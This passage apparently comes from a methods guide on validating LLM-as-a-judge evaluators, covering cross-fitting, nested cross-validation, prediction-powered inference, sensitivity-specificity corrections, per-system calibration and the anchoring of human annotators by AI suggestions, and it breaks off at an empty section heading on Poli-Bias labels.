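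Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) split their data carefully in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They tested whether LLM judges notice errors they had planted in notes of medical consultations, and ran an automatic search for a better judge prompt. Several notes can come from one consultation, so they split the data by consultation rather than by note. The search used 65 of the 112 consultations. They set aside the other 47 before the search began and based every held-out result on them.

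### Cross-fitting step by step

A single split is potentially wasteful, as Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, point out, because the training labels contribute nothing further once the model is built. Their own method, cross-prediction, uses rotation to estimate averages over unlabelled data. The same rotation can estimate an evaluator's agreement with people:

1. Choose the grouping that suits the evaluator's intended use, such as by question or by annotator, and assign whole groups at random to five folds of about equal size.
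2. Set one fold aside.
3. Build an evaluator from scratch with the other four folds. Repeat every step that uses labels, including training the weights, searching for a prompt, picking few-shot examples, choosing a judge model, fitting a calibration map and setting a threshold. If a step needs labels to compare candidates, take them from these four folds, again in whole groups.
4. Freeze the evaluator, run it on the fold set aside, and record whether each verdict matches the human label.
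5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until each fold has been set aside once, starting from scratch each time.
6. Add up the matches from all five folds and divide by the total number of labels.
7. Run the same procedure on all the labels to build the evaluator that people will use.

*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) rotates five folds in this way to predict labels for a collection of texts. It uses the same folds for the two main methods it compares, so that a lucky split cannot favour one of them.

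If the comparisons in step 3 use their own rotating folds, the procedure is called nested cross-validation. The developer chooses settings on the inner folds and measures the result on the outer ones. A developer who picks a prompt using all 1,000 labels and then cross-fits only the calibration map is still auditing the evaluator on labels that helped choose its prompt.

The harm from skipping the nesting varies. *LLM-Based Embeddings for Program Analysis and Optimization* (2026) classifies short programs and compares nested results with the validation scores of the best models. The highest accuracy was 92.06% with nesting and 95.04% without it on one set of labels, and 88.38% and 92.28% on another. These are the highest scores, not averages, so they may exaggerate the typical effect. A random split could also put identical source code on both sides, so the paper repeated the analysis with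 seven groups of related programs, holding out each group in turn and rotating through the other six to choose the settings.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found almost no effect. It trained classifiers on language models' internal states to detect correct answers, and scored them by AUC, the probability of ranking a random correct case above a random incorrect one. For one model, AUC was 0.905 when the number of dimensions was chosen inside each fold and 0.910 when it was fixed at eight. For a second model, choosing inside each fold gave the higher AUC, 0.788 against 0.761. But the inner folds consistently chose between five and eight dimensions, so there was little room for selection to raise the score by chance. There is much more room in a search over hundreds of prompts.

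Nesting requires little extra computing time when the candidates are a fixed list of prompts. Apart from any randomness in the judge, a prompt produces the same verdict on an item whichever fold the item is in, so the developer can run every prompt once, store the verdicts and repeat only the choice of prompt. A loop that rewrites a rubric based on its errors, like the one Harada and colleagues used for essays, has to run again in every fold because different errors lead to different rubrics.

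The *Methodological Guide* argues that nested cross-validation is less useful for prompts than for trained models, because the language model's weights never change. This is true for any single prompt, but the choice among prompts can still differ from fold to fold. In the earlier example of 50 prompts that all agree with people 80% of the time, choosing the best prompt and scoring it on the same 1,000 labels gives about 83% agreement, while choosing on four folds and scoring on the fifth gives 80% on average.

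### An example with 1,000 labels

Suppose each of five folds has 200 labels, and the evaluators match 150, 156, 148, 160 and 154 of them. That makes 768 matches out of 1,000, or 76.8%. The simple standard error treats the 1,000 results as independent:

√(0.768 × 0.232 / 1,000) = 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points.

An approximate 95% interval runs from 74.2% to 79.4%.

The results for single folds range from 74% to 80%. A developer who had made only one of these splits could have reported any of the five figures, depending on the draw. The differences don't suggest that any of the five evaluators is unusually good or bad, because the standard deviation of the results is 2.4 points and chance alone would produce about 3.0 with 200 labels in each fold.

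### What the 76.8% certifies

The figure estimates the average agreement of five evaluators, each built on 800 labels. The final evaluator, from step 7, is a sixth one built on all 1,000 labels, so no labels are left to test it on. The refitting gap is the difference between the average agreement of the five and the true agreement of the final evaluator.

Part of the gap comes from the extra labels. An evaluator trained on 1,000 labels is usually a little better than one trained on 800, so the cross-fitted figure tends to be slightly low. The size of this effect depends on how flexible the evaluator is, as the earlier regression example with 200 ratings shows. Five-fold cross-fitting would fit each regression on 160 of those ratings. The table gives the expected squared error on new items.

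| Parameters | Built on 160 ratings | Built on all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.505 |
| 50 | 0.729 | 0.668 |
| 150 | 8.833 | 2.031 |

For a calibration with two parameters, the gap is negligible. With 150 parameters, cross-fitting would overstate the final error more than fourfold. Using more folds narrows the gap because each regression is fitted to more of the data. With ten folds, the expected error in the last row falls from 8.833 to 3.086, but the developer has to fit ten regressions.

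For an evaluator with no such formula, the developer can estimate this part of the gap by also building versions on fewer labels. For a similar correction, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, assume that the gap between the error and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If cross-fitted agreement is 75.2% with 400 labels and 76.8% with 800, then under their assumption going from 800 to 1,000 labels would add another 0.3 points. Language models may not follow this pattern closely, but such a result would suggest that the extra 200 labels matter little.

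The rest of the gap comes from how this particular evaluator turned out. Bates and colleagues prove that, for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the true error of the model fitted to the same data, given the inputs. An analyst could cross-validate on a second set of labels for the same items and estimate that model's error equally well. In a simulation with 100 observations and 20 inputs, the correlation between the two errors was below 1%. Penalising large weights raised it to as much as 15% in a related simulation. Cross-validation therefore estimates a procedure's average error better than it estimates the error of the particular model the procedure produced.

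The choice among 50 equal prompts shows how this can happen. If one prompt wins in all five folds, the cross-fitted figure is that prompt's agreement with all 1,000 labels, including any luck that helped it win. The average over many repetitions is still 80% because, when the prompts' scores are close, a prompt that wins on four folds tends to do badly on the fifth, and these low results balance the high ones. The developer sees only one repetition and can't tell whether its result is high or low.

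This matters little for a stable procedure with few parameters. It matters more when a model is fine-tuned on few labels, or when repeated prompt searches can produce very different prompts. Five searches may produce good prompts on average even though the final search produces a poor one.

If a developer tries to avoid the gap by skipping the final rebuild and keeping the evaluator that scored 80%, choosing the best of five brings back the winner's curse. If all five were equally good, the highest-scoring one would look about 3.5 points better than it was.

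A small untouched audit set lets the developer measure the final evaluator directly. The developer sets 200 labels aside at the start, cross-fits on the other 800, rebuilds the evaluator on all 800, and measures it once on the 200. This measurement has the same guarantee as a single split, provided the developer doesn't return to tuning after seeing the result. But the standard errors are about 1.5 points for the cross-fitted figure and 3.0 for the audit, so the two could differ by nearly 7 points through chance alone. The audit would catch a final run that had gone badly wrong, but not a loss of 2 points.

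### When the standard error is too small

The standard error of 1.3 points assumes that the 1,000 results are independent. They aren't quite, because any two of the five evaluators share 600 of their 800 tuning labels, and each label is used to test one evaluator and tune the other four. An unrepresentative batch of labels can affect results in several folds at once.

Even very small correlations matter because there are so many pairs of results. If the average correlation between two results is ρ, the variance of the overall figure is 1 + 999ρ times what it would be if the results were independent. A correlation of 0.001 would double the variance and raise the standard error from 1.3 to 1.9 points. Nobody can reliably estimate such a small correlation from the data. Bates and colleagues cite a 2004 proof that a single run of cross-validation cannot provide an unbiased estimate of this variance.

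They simulated a yes-or-no task with 90 observations and 1,000 inputs, only four of which mattered. Intervals designed to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to meet the 10% target. The problem was milder in a linear model with ten observations per input, where the intervals missed about 15% of the time.

Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They prove that if the fitting procedure is stable, meaning roughly that replacing one training example barely changes the errors on new items, the simple formula is correct with enough data. In their experiments, which used ten folds and 700 to 11,000 observations, 95% intervals covered the target about 95% of the time, even with 700 observations. Intervals from a single split were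 also valid but much wider.

The studies are easier to reconcile once we see that they test coverage of different errors. Bayle and colleagues' intervals are for the average error of the models built during cross-validation, which in the example are the five evaluators, each built on 800 labels. Bates and colleagues checked whether the intervals cover the error of the final model or the average error of the procedure. They also used much smaller samples and, in their worst cases, far more inputs than observations. *Confidence intervals for the Cox model test error from cross-validation* (2022) also found the simple intervals too narrow for a model of survival times, and notes that the exact conditions under which they fail are not yet fully understood.

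In the example, 1.3 points is probably about right if the labels are used only to fit a two-parameter calibration. The figure is harder to trust after an automatic prompt search, because changing a few labels can change which prompt is selected. This matters little if the competing prompts give the same verdicts on most items. It could matter more if the labels are also used to choose the judge model.

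Comparisons between two evaluators need more caution. Bayle and colleagues made a neural network and a random forest less stable and tested which had the lower error. Every method they tried except the single split produced too many false positives. The intervals for each model's error remained accurate because item-to-item variation was large enough to outweigh the effect of the instability. When two models make mistakes on the same items, much of that variation cancels in the comparison, so the instability has a larger relative effect. A developer who cross-fits two tuning methods and finds a 1-point difference should be cautious about treating it as real.

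Bates and colleagues repeatedly hold out a fold, cross-validate on the rest, and use the difference between the two results to widen the interval. They also call this nested cross-validation, although it isn't used to choose settings. The correction brought coverage much closer to the target in most of their experiments, but needed about 1,000 times as many model fits as ordinary cross-validation. That is practical for a regression that takes a fraction of a second to fit, but not for a reward model. The standard error from an untouched audit set doesn't need this correction, because the set is used to test one fixed evaluator.

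Neither the stability of the procedure nor this correction accounts for grouped labels. If several labels share a question, the developer has to calculate the standard error from the results for whole questions.

### Why a person's prompt cannot be cross-fitted

Step 5 requires the developer to start from scratch, but a person who has read the labels can't do that. Suppose an engineer reads all 1,000 labels, notices that annotators dislike answers that open with an apology, and adds a line about it to the judge's prompt. Setting a fold aside afterwards doesn't remove that line, even if the only examples of the pattern were in that fold.

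Cross-fitting a finished prompt of this kind does not change its measured agreement with the labels that the engineer read. The prompt gives the same verdicts however the labels are divided, so pooling the folds gives the original score. If Kochelka and colleagues had divided their 540 tuning labels into five folds and pooled DeepSeek's verdicts, they would have got the same weighted kappa of 0.555, well above the 0.350 on held-out labels.

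It is usually better to limit which labels the engineer reads than to have five engineers each write a prompt from a different 800 labels. Using five engineers would take five times the work, and the result would describe the average engineer's prompt rather than the one that goes into use. Instead, one engineer can work freely on, say, 150 labels that belong to none of the folds, then hand over to an automatic search that the developer cross-fits on the other 850. The engineer's ideas will still shape every fold, but they will come from labels that aren't used in the measurement.

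An AI agent that writes prompts can start each fold from scratch if the developer first clears its conversation, notes and saved files. An agent that keeps a log of earlier errors carries information from one fold to the next, as the engineer does.

People can also leak information by reacting to the results. If a developer runs the whole procedure, sees 76.8%, changes the search settings and runs it again, all five folds have influenced the evaluator. One such change may add only a tiny bias, but a developer who tries 20 versions and reports the best has used the 1,000 labels for tuning. An automatic rule for choosing among the 20 versions could run inside step 3 and be tested fairly on the outer folds, but a person's decision to try a twenty-first version could not.

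### Choosing a design

The table compares the three designs for 1,000 labels and agreement near 77%. A run means building one evaluator from start to finish.

| | One split (800 + 200) | Five-fold cross-fitting | Cross-fitting on 800, plus a final audit on 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the figure describes | The evaluator in use | The average of five evaluators built on 800 labels | The average of five built on 640, and separately the evaluator in use |
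| Labels that build the evaluator in use | 800 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Standard error | 3.0 points | 1.3 points if the procedure is stable | 1.5 points if stable; 3.0 for the final audit |
| Runs | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Valid for a prompt written from the tuning labels | Yes | No | Only the final audit |

The combined design certifies the final evaluator no more precisely than one split does, since both use the same 200 labels. Its five extra runs give the developer more information about how well the tuning procedure works. This helps in choosing a procedure, such as fine-tuning a judge or searching for a prompt, before using the audit set. A developer who has already chosen a procedure can use one split to save computing time.

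Cross-fitting alone makes most sense when labels are scarce and tuning is automatic. With 150 labels, a 20% audit set would contain 30 labels and give a standard error of 7.7 points, too large to distinguish a good judge from a mediocre one. Cross-fitting would reduce that to about 3.4 points, or somewhat more if the procedure is unstable. With 10,000 labels there is little reason to cross-fit, because holding out 2,000 gives a standard error of 0.9 points and still leaves 8,000 for tuning.

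## Correcting a judge's scores with labels that also fitted it

Once a judge has passed its audit, developers use it to estimate how good an AI system is, such as the share of a chatbot's responses that people would accept. The judge's raw average can misstate that share even when the judge agrees closely with people. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives an example in which a judge reached "substantial agreement" with human raters, yet tests on its raw scores produced a highly significant finding that was false. In simulations with numerical scores, such false positives were often most likely when agreement was "almost perfect", possibly because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias looks statistically significant.

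The usual way to correct a judge's scores is to measure its average error on human-labelled items and subtract it. If those labels also helped fit the judge, the measured error is often too small, so the correction removes too little. Arawjo notes that tools for building LLM judges rarely separate the labels used to align a judge from those used to validate it.

### The PPI estimate

Suppose a developer has N responses with only a judge's score and n others with both a judge's score and a human label. Write f(X) for the judge's score on an item and Y for the human label. PPI estimates the average human label as

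(average of f(X) over the N unlabelled items) − (average of f(X) − Y over the n labelled items).

The first term is what the judge reports, and the second is how far its scores run above people's on average. The estimate is unbiased if both groups of items are random samples from the same population and neither group influenced the judge. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give its variance as

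(variance of the judge's scores) / N + (variance of the judge's errors) / n.

Judge scores are cheap, so N is usually large and the second part is much larger than the first. Developers therefore gain from PPI when the judge's errors vary less than the human labels.

The evaluator in the first section's table wrongly accepts 8 responses in 100 and wrongly rejects 4. Its average error is 0.04, and its errors have a variance of 0.118, compared with 0.16 for the human labels. With plenty of unlabelled responses, PPI needs about 74% as many human labels as an estimate from human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the evaluator's scores by a weight that minimises the estimate's variance. Here that weight is about 0.65, which lowers the requirement to 64%.

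As a rule of thumb, PPI++ saves a share of labels equal to the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels. Here the squared correlation is 0.36, so a judge with 88% agreement saves only about a third of the labels. Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2.

### How reuse cancels the correction

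Suppose people would accept 60% of a chatbot's responses, but a fine-tuned judge accepts 70% of new ones. The developer fitted the judge to 200 human labels, and it memorised all of them. Because the judge makes no errors on those 200 items, PPI with the same labels makes no correction, and the estimate stays at 70%. Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* to show why the labels used to fit a judge can't safely be used to correct its scores.

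The table compares the result with a correction from 200 labels that were not used to fit the judge. It assumes 10,000 unlabelled responses and a judge that wrongly accepts 15% of new responses and wrongly rejects 5%.

| | The 200 fitting labels | 200 held-out labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average judge verdict on unlabelled responses | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Average of judge verdict minus human label | 0.00 | 0.10 |
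| PPI estimate | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Standard error | 0.005 | 0.031 |

Reuse also makes the wrong estimate look precise. The errors on the fitting labels don't vary, so the 95% interval runs from 69% to 71%, compared with 54% to 66% with held-out labels.

A judge that had memorised only half of its labels, and treated the other half like new items, would have an average error of 0.05 on the 200 labelled items, and PPI would return 0.65. In general, the expected bias from reuse is the fitted judge's average score on new items minus its average score on the items it was fitted to. This bias can be positive or negative. It can even be zero for a judge that has memorised every label, if its errors on new items cancel out, but the interval would still be far too narrow.

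The average error on the fitting labels can also be zero for a harmless reason. When a developer calibrates a judge by ordinary linear regression with an intercept, the errors on the fitting labels always average exactly zero. PPI with those labels then returns the average calibrated score on the unlabelled items. With two parameters and 200 labels, that average is usually close to the right answer, since the intercept has already removed the judge's bias. A developer can't tell from an average error of zero whether calibration has removed the bias or the judge has memorised the labels.

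### Cross-prediction

The developer can avoid the problem with one split, fitting the judge on some labels and computing the correction from the rest. Zrnic and Candès avoid losing the fitting labels by rotating the split, with the same fold procedure that developers can use to certify an evaluator. With K folds, let fⱼ be the version of the judge built without fold j. The cross-prediction estimate is

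(1/K) Σⱼ (average of fⱼ(X) over the unlabelled items) − (1/n) Σⱼ Σ (fⱼ(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ),

where the inner sum runs over the labelled items i in fold j. Every version scores all the unlabelled items, but a labelled item gets a score only from the version that never saw its label.

This estimate is unbiased because an item in fold j had no influence on fⱼ. To that version of the judge, the item is another random draw from the population, with the same expected score as an unlabelled item. The expected scores in the two terms therefore cancel, leaving only the average human label. Suppose one version accepts 75% of the chatbot's responses and another accepts 66%. Their errors on held-out items will average about 0.15 and 0.06, and subtracting these gives about 60% in both cases.

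The refitting gap that complicates certification doesn't matter here, because the developer wants to know about the chatbot and uses the five judges only to measure it. However, with five folds, five judges have to score every unlabelled response, which takes little computation for a calibration map but a lot for a fine-tuned model.

Zrnic and Candès compared cross-prediction with PPI after a single split and with using human or field labels alone. They repeated each task 100 times with different data and recorded how much the ends of the confidence intervals varied. The table gives the standard deviation of the lower end, with the smallest value in each row in bold.

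| Task | Labels | Labels alone | PPI, one split | Cross-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, inputs useless for prediction | 100 | **0.212** | 0.384 | 0.269 |
| Simulation, inputs explain half the variance | 100 | 0.191 | 0.275 | **0.177** |
| Simulation, inputs explain all the variance | 100 | 0.214 | 0.105 | **0.059** |
| Share of Amazon parcels deforested | 319 | 0.0195 | 0.0200 | **0.0158** |
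| Share of galaxies with spiral arms | 10,000 | 0.0037 | 0.0036 | **0.0029** |

Cross-prediction was steadier than the single split every time and gave narrower intervals. The intervals from all three methods contained the true value about as often as intended. When the inputs carried no information, using the labels alone worked best because the predictions only added noise. None of these tasks involved an LLM judge. The galaxy task is the closest, since it involved fine-tuning a neural network on human annotations and then estimating a proportion.

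On the deforestation data, the pair also fitted the model to all the labels and reused them for the correction. The intervals became narrower but contained the true value less than the intended 90% of the time. The shortfall shrank as the number of labels rose from 319 to 957.

### When reuse without folds is valid

Chernozhukov and colleagues extend these results from averages to a wider class of quantities, including treatment effects in randomised trials. They prove that, with cross-fitting, the estimate is exactly unbiased at any sample size, whatever algorithm fits the predictor. The labelled and unlabelled samples must be independent, the fitting must not use the unlabelled sample, and the variances must be finite.

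A valid confidence interval also requires the fitted predictors to converge to some fixed predictor as labels accumulate, although that predictor can be poor and the convergence slow. The interval uses only the fits from the folds. Zrnic and Candès instead estimate the variance by refitting on random subsets of the labels, 30 times in their simulations, which would take a lot of compute for a reward model.

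Chernozhukov and colleagues also give two sets of conditions under which a developer can fit and correct with the same labels.

One set of conditions requires the possible differences between the fitted predictor and its limit to belong to a sufficiently simple class of functions. Roughly, the complexity of that class must grow more slowly than the square root of the number of labels, and the differences must shrink fast enough to offset that growth.

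The other set concerns stability. Suppose the developer replaces one labelled item with a fresh one, refits, and records how much the prediction changes for the replaced item and for an unrelated new item. The typical changes, multiplied by √n, must shrink to zero as n grows. For a linear calibration with p parameters, the change for the replaced item is about p/n times the noise in a label, so the product is about p/√n times that noise. With 400 labels, the multiple is 0.1 for a calibration with two parameters and 2.5 for one with 50. A lookup table fails because removing an item changes the prediction for that item by an amount that doesn't shrink as n grows.

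These conditions are consistent with Lee and Kim's result that reuse is safe for one smooth type of regression. But they describe what happens as the number of labels grows without limit, so a developer can't use them to judge whether 400 labels are enough. They are also hard to check for a fine-tuned judge or a prompt search. Cross-fitting takes more computation but makes the estimate unbiased without any such check.

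The paper's experiment suggests how much developers can gain by using the same labels, with cross-fitting, both to fit a predictor and to correct its predictions. It used a trial in which 1,000 low-income adults received $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 received $50. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted each person's outcomes from a baseline survey, and the analysis treated only 10% of the real outcomes as labels. Averaged over 14 outcomes, PPI with the raw predictions reduced the variance by 19.6% compared with using the labels alone. Predictors fitted to the labels with cross-fitting reduced it by up to 27.6%, and the resulting 95% intervals contained the full-trial result 94.7% of the time. Part of the extra gain came from giving the fitted predictors more information about each person. The model was also trained after the trial's results were published, which could have made its predictions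 unusually good.

The fitted predictors were weighted combinations of several models, and the weights were estimated from the same labels as the correction. Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that the corrected estimate may therefore no longer be exactly unbiased, although the confidence intervals remain valid in large samples. Choosing among judges by their errors on the correction labels reuses those labels in a similar way.

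### Correcting with sensitivity and specificity

Lee and colleagues use a different correction, which epidemiologists developed in the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It works backwards from the judge's acceptance rate to the rate at which people would accept:

estimated rate = (judge's acceptance rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The evaluator in the first section has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%. It accepts 67.5% of responses from a system whose true rate is 50%. The formula gives (0.675 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.275/0.55, or 50%.

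Reusing the labels undermines this correction too. A judge that has memorised its labels appears to have 100% sensitivity and specificity, so the formula returns the raw 67.5%. If fitting had only raised the apparent sensitivity to 97% and the apparent specificity to 80%, the estimate would be 62%, still 12 points too high.

The denominator, called Youden's J, measures how well the judge separates good responses from bad ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Because the formula divides by J, it magnifies every error in the measured rates. With J at 0.55, a 1-point error in the acceptance rate becomes 1.8 points in the estimate, and with J at 0.1 it becomes 10 points.

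In return, the correction can handle a change in response quality. Suppose the developer labels responses from a strong system and then evaluates the weaker one. People accept 80% of the strong system's responses, and the judge overestimates that rate by 4 percentage points. PPI would subtract those 4 points from the judge's 67.5% for the weaker system and report 63.5%. Correcting with the judge's sensitivity and specificity gives the correct 50%, provided the judge's error rates are the same for both systems.

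In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested this advantage on 9,999 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. They varied the share of positive labels in the calibration set from 30% to 70%, while the test set stayed at about 51%. The bias of Lee and colleagues' correction averaged less than 0.7 points. Landesberg and Narayan's own method, which translates the judge's scores into expected labels, was off by 14 points at either extreme. When the shares in the two sets matched, their method was more accurate, with a typical error of 0.9 points compared with 3.2 for Lee and colleagues' correction.

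### One calibration set for several AI systems

A judge's sensitivity and specificity depend on whose responses it is judging. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that measuring them once and reusing them for every new system can go badly wrong, even with labels that had no part in building the judge.

Fiedler compared two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. The true labels came from answer keys, so human disagreement did not affect them. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's on the biology questions, in percentage points.

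| Estimate | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Sensitivity and specificity from Qwen 2.5's labels only | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Sensitivity and specificity from each model's own labels | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ with each model's own labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

With the shared calibration set, both judges put the better model far behind, and the 95% intervals excluded zero.

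When two systems share a calibration set, the formula simplifies to the difference in their raw acceptance rates divided by J. If J is positive, the correction can therefore magnify a raw difference but can't reverse it. Mistral Large's J for Qwen 2.5 was 0.382, so a raw difference of −12.7 became about −33 after correction.

The raw difference was wrong because the judges treated the two models differently. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen 2.5's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Gemma 4 31B also accepted 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct answers, so the cause may be how Gemma 3 wrote its reasoning rather than something peculiar to one judge. The answer key would count a correct answer with thin reasoning as correct, but a judge following the instructions could fairly reject it.

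Measuring each model's rates separately removed the confident error but gave intervals roughly 100 points wide, because J for Gemma 3 was close to zero. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size, using no more labels in total than the shared calibration. With Mistral Large as the judge, the PPI++ interval narrowly excluded the true value.

The true difference between the two models on the maths questions was only 0.3 points. The judges' J was moderate for both models and didn't differ detectably between them, so using one calibration for both looked defensible. However, the shared calibration put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ estimated differences of −0.9 and −0.8 points, with intervals that included the true difference.

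Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. A large difference is a reason not to share, but the maths results show that a small one doesn't make sharing safe. The check also requires labels for every system, which reduces the saving from sharing.

### Testing a calibration on each system

Landesberg and Narayan also accept that each new system needs some labels, and use them to test whether an existing calibration still works. Their procedure, Causal Judge Evaluation, has three steps:

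1. Label a small slice of one system's responses, and fit a calibration that turns the judge's score into an expected label. The calibration can also take account of response length.
2. For each other system, collect about 50 to 200 fresh labels and calculate the residuals, meaning each label minus its calibrated score.
3. If the average residual is close enough to zero, reuse the calibration. If not, refit it for that system or decline to report an absolute score.

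The second step needs fresh labels. The calibration uses isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the score rises, and the fitted values have the same average as the labels. The residuals on the slice used for fitting therefore always average zero, and a test on that slice would pass however poor the calibration was.

The main experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five systems. Llama 3.3 70B was the base system for the calibration. The other four were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system set up to give unhelpful, confusing answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge. GPT-5 stood in for human raters and supplied all the "true" labels, on a scale from 0 to 1.

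The calibration passed for three of the four other systems. For the unhelpful one, the average residual was −0.31, so the calibrated scores overstated its quality by nearly a third of the scale. This error arose because the calibration was fitted to ordinary responses, and the same judge score corresponded to lower quality in deliberately bad ones. Reusing labels didn't cause it. The calibration also failed in a separate test on programming tasks when GPT-4o mini judged its own code, with an average residual of −0.065.

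A shift of 0.31 is easy to detect, so the experiment is weaker evidence about subtler failures. If residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the developer collects 100 labels per system, the test would miss a shift of 0.05 about half the time at the significance level Landesberg and Narayan used for four systems. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano also come from the same company and may share some preferences, so the residuals might be larger if people provided the labels.

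The experiment also tested 95% intervals that treated the fitted calibration as exact. With 1,000 prompts and labels for 5% of them, these intervals contained the true value only 21% of the time. Landesberg and Narayan raised this to 95% by refitting the calibration on thousands of resampled datasets and taking the residuals from folds left out of the fit. They scored all the responses with a calibration fitted to every label, so the cancellation in cross-prediction was no longer exact, but the remaining bias was evidently small.

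When a system fails the test, a developer could add the average residual to its calibrated score, which is the PPI correction in another form. Landesberg and Narayan advise against relying on this by default, because it fixes only the average and leaves errors on particular kinds of response. But if the developer wants only the system's average quality, fixing the average is enough, and there is a case for adding the residual even when the system passes, since a pass doesn't show that the shift is zero.

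## Human labels influenced by the judge they check

Every method so far assumes that the judge did not influence the human labels. This assumption fails when annotators see the judge's verdict before giving their own, or when they edit labels the judge drafted. In Efron's formula, the covariance between verdict and label is again positive, but this time because the verdict influences the label. Splitting the labels into training and audit sets does not remove this covariance, because it arises on every item labeled this way, including items the judge was not trained on.

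Suppose annotators adopt the verdict they see on a share s of the items, whatever the items contain, and judge the rest for themselves. If the judge would agree with unaided people at a rate of A, then

measured agreement = s + (1 − s)A.

If A is 75% and s is 40%, the audit result is 85%, and a thousand more labels collected the same way would give 85% again.

A judge that resembles the one the annotators saw also gets an inflated score. Suppose the annotators saw verdicts from version 1 of a judge. Version 2 agrees with version 1 on 95% of items and with unaided people on 75%. An unrelated judge agrees with version 1 on 75% of items and with unaided people on 80%. With s at 40%, version 2 scores 0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 75% = 83%, while the unrelated judge scores 0.40 × 75% + 0.60 × 80% = 78%. The developer would therefore choose version 2, even though it agrees with unaided people less often.

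### Blind and assisted annotation compared

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had crowdworkers mark which of 20 themes appeared in each of 200 excerpts from community discussions about health and vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw a language model's suggested themes. The researchers scored the models against the human labels using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses themes or wrongly adds them. GPT-4 scored 0.47 on the unaided labels and 0.79 on labels from people who had seen its suggestions. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 0.44 and 0.79. One theme, "basing decisions on data", went from 4 excerpts to 19 when people saw GPT-4's suggestions.

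The task had no answer key, so some of the rise could be a real improvement, because the suggestions may have reminded people of themes they had overlooked. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) could separate the two effects in *Human-AI Complementarity* because they had reference labels from trained fact-checkers. A baseline group of crowdworkers checked sentences from a chatbot's answers on their own, and other groups saw some or all of an AI fact-checker's output. The table covers the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. The AI's verdicts were right for 60.5% of them.

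| What the raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | about 58% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | about 62% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | about 74% |

(The approximate figures follow from the other published numbers. They treat every wrong rating on a sentence the AI got wrong as agreement with the AI, although a few raters will have answered that they couldn't tell.)

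Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised their agreement with the AI by about 15 points, but raised the accuracy of their labels by only 2.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The raters had read warnings that the AI could be wrong, and offering a bonus for accuracy did not reduce their reliance on it. The sentences were difficult, so the effect is probably smaller on easy items, where people and the AI would mostly agree anyway.

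People who edit drafts seem to miss the errors that an audit most needs to find. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to review emissions figures presented as an AI's extractions from company reports. The researchers had written the figures and planted errors in them. Reviewers caught 82% of the mistyped numbers but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. They also rejected fewer figures when they had to type in the correct value. Every participant saw a draft, so the experiment doesn't show how many of these mistakes people would have made without one.

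High agreement among annotators isn't reassuring, because they may all be following the same suggestions. Schroeder's five annotators unanimously accepted 38% of GPT-4's suggestions when the interface highlighted them in advance, compared with 8% when annotators worked unaided.

Blind labelling can take longer, although Schroeder's annotators were no faster with suggestions. For *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators corrected a model's draft labels on 40 texts, then tried labelling without them. Agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the team went back to correcting drafts. That sample is too small to show that drafts are harmless. A developer can limit the extra time by using drafts for the tuning set and blind labels for the audit set. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends measuring the effect of drafts by comparing results from fully manual labels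 with results from labels that people have only verified.

*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) objects that blind labelling leaves experts unsupported on complex questions. It proposes that experts decide what information a good answer must contain and the AI only checks whether that information is there. This avoids anchoring the experts, but their criteria become part of the evaluator, so an audit still needs separate labels. Jain's results suggest another compromise, showing annotators the evidence but hiding the verdict. But the AI still selects the evidence, and showing it no longer improved accuracy in a later round with more practised raters.

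### The Poli-Bias labels

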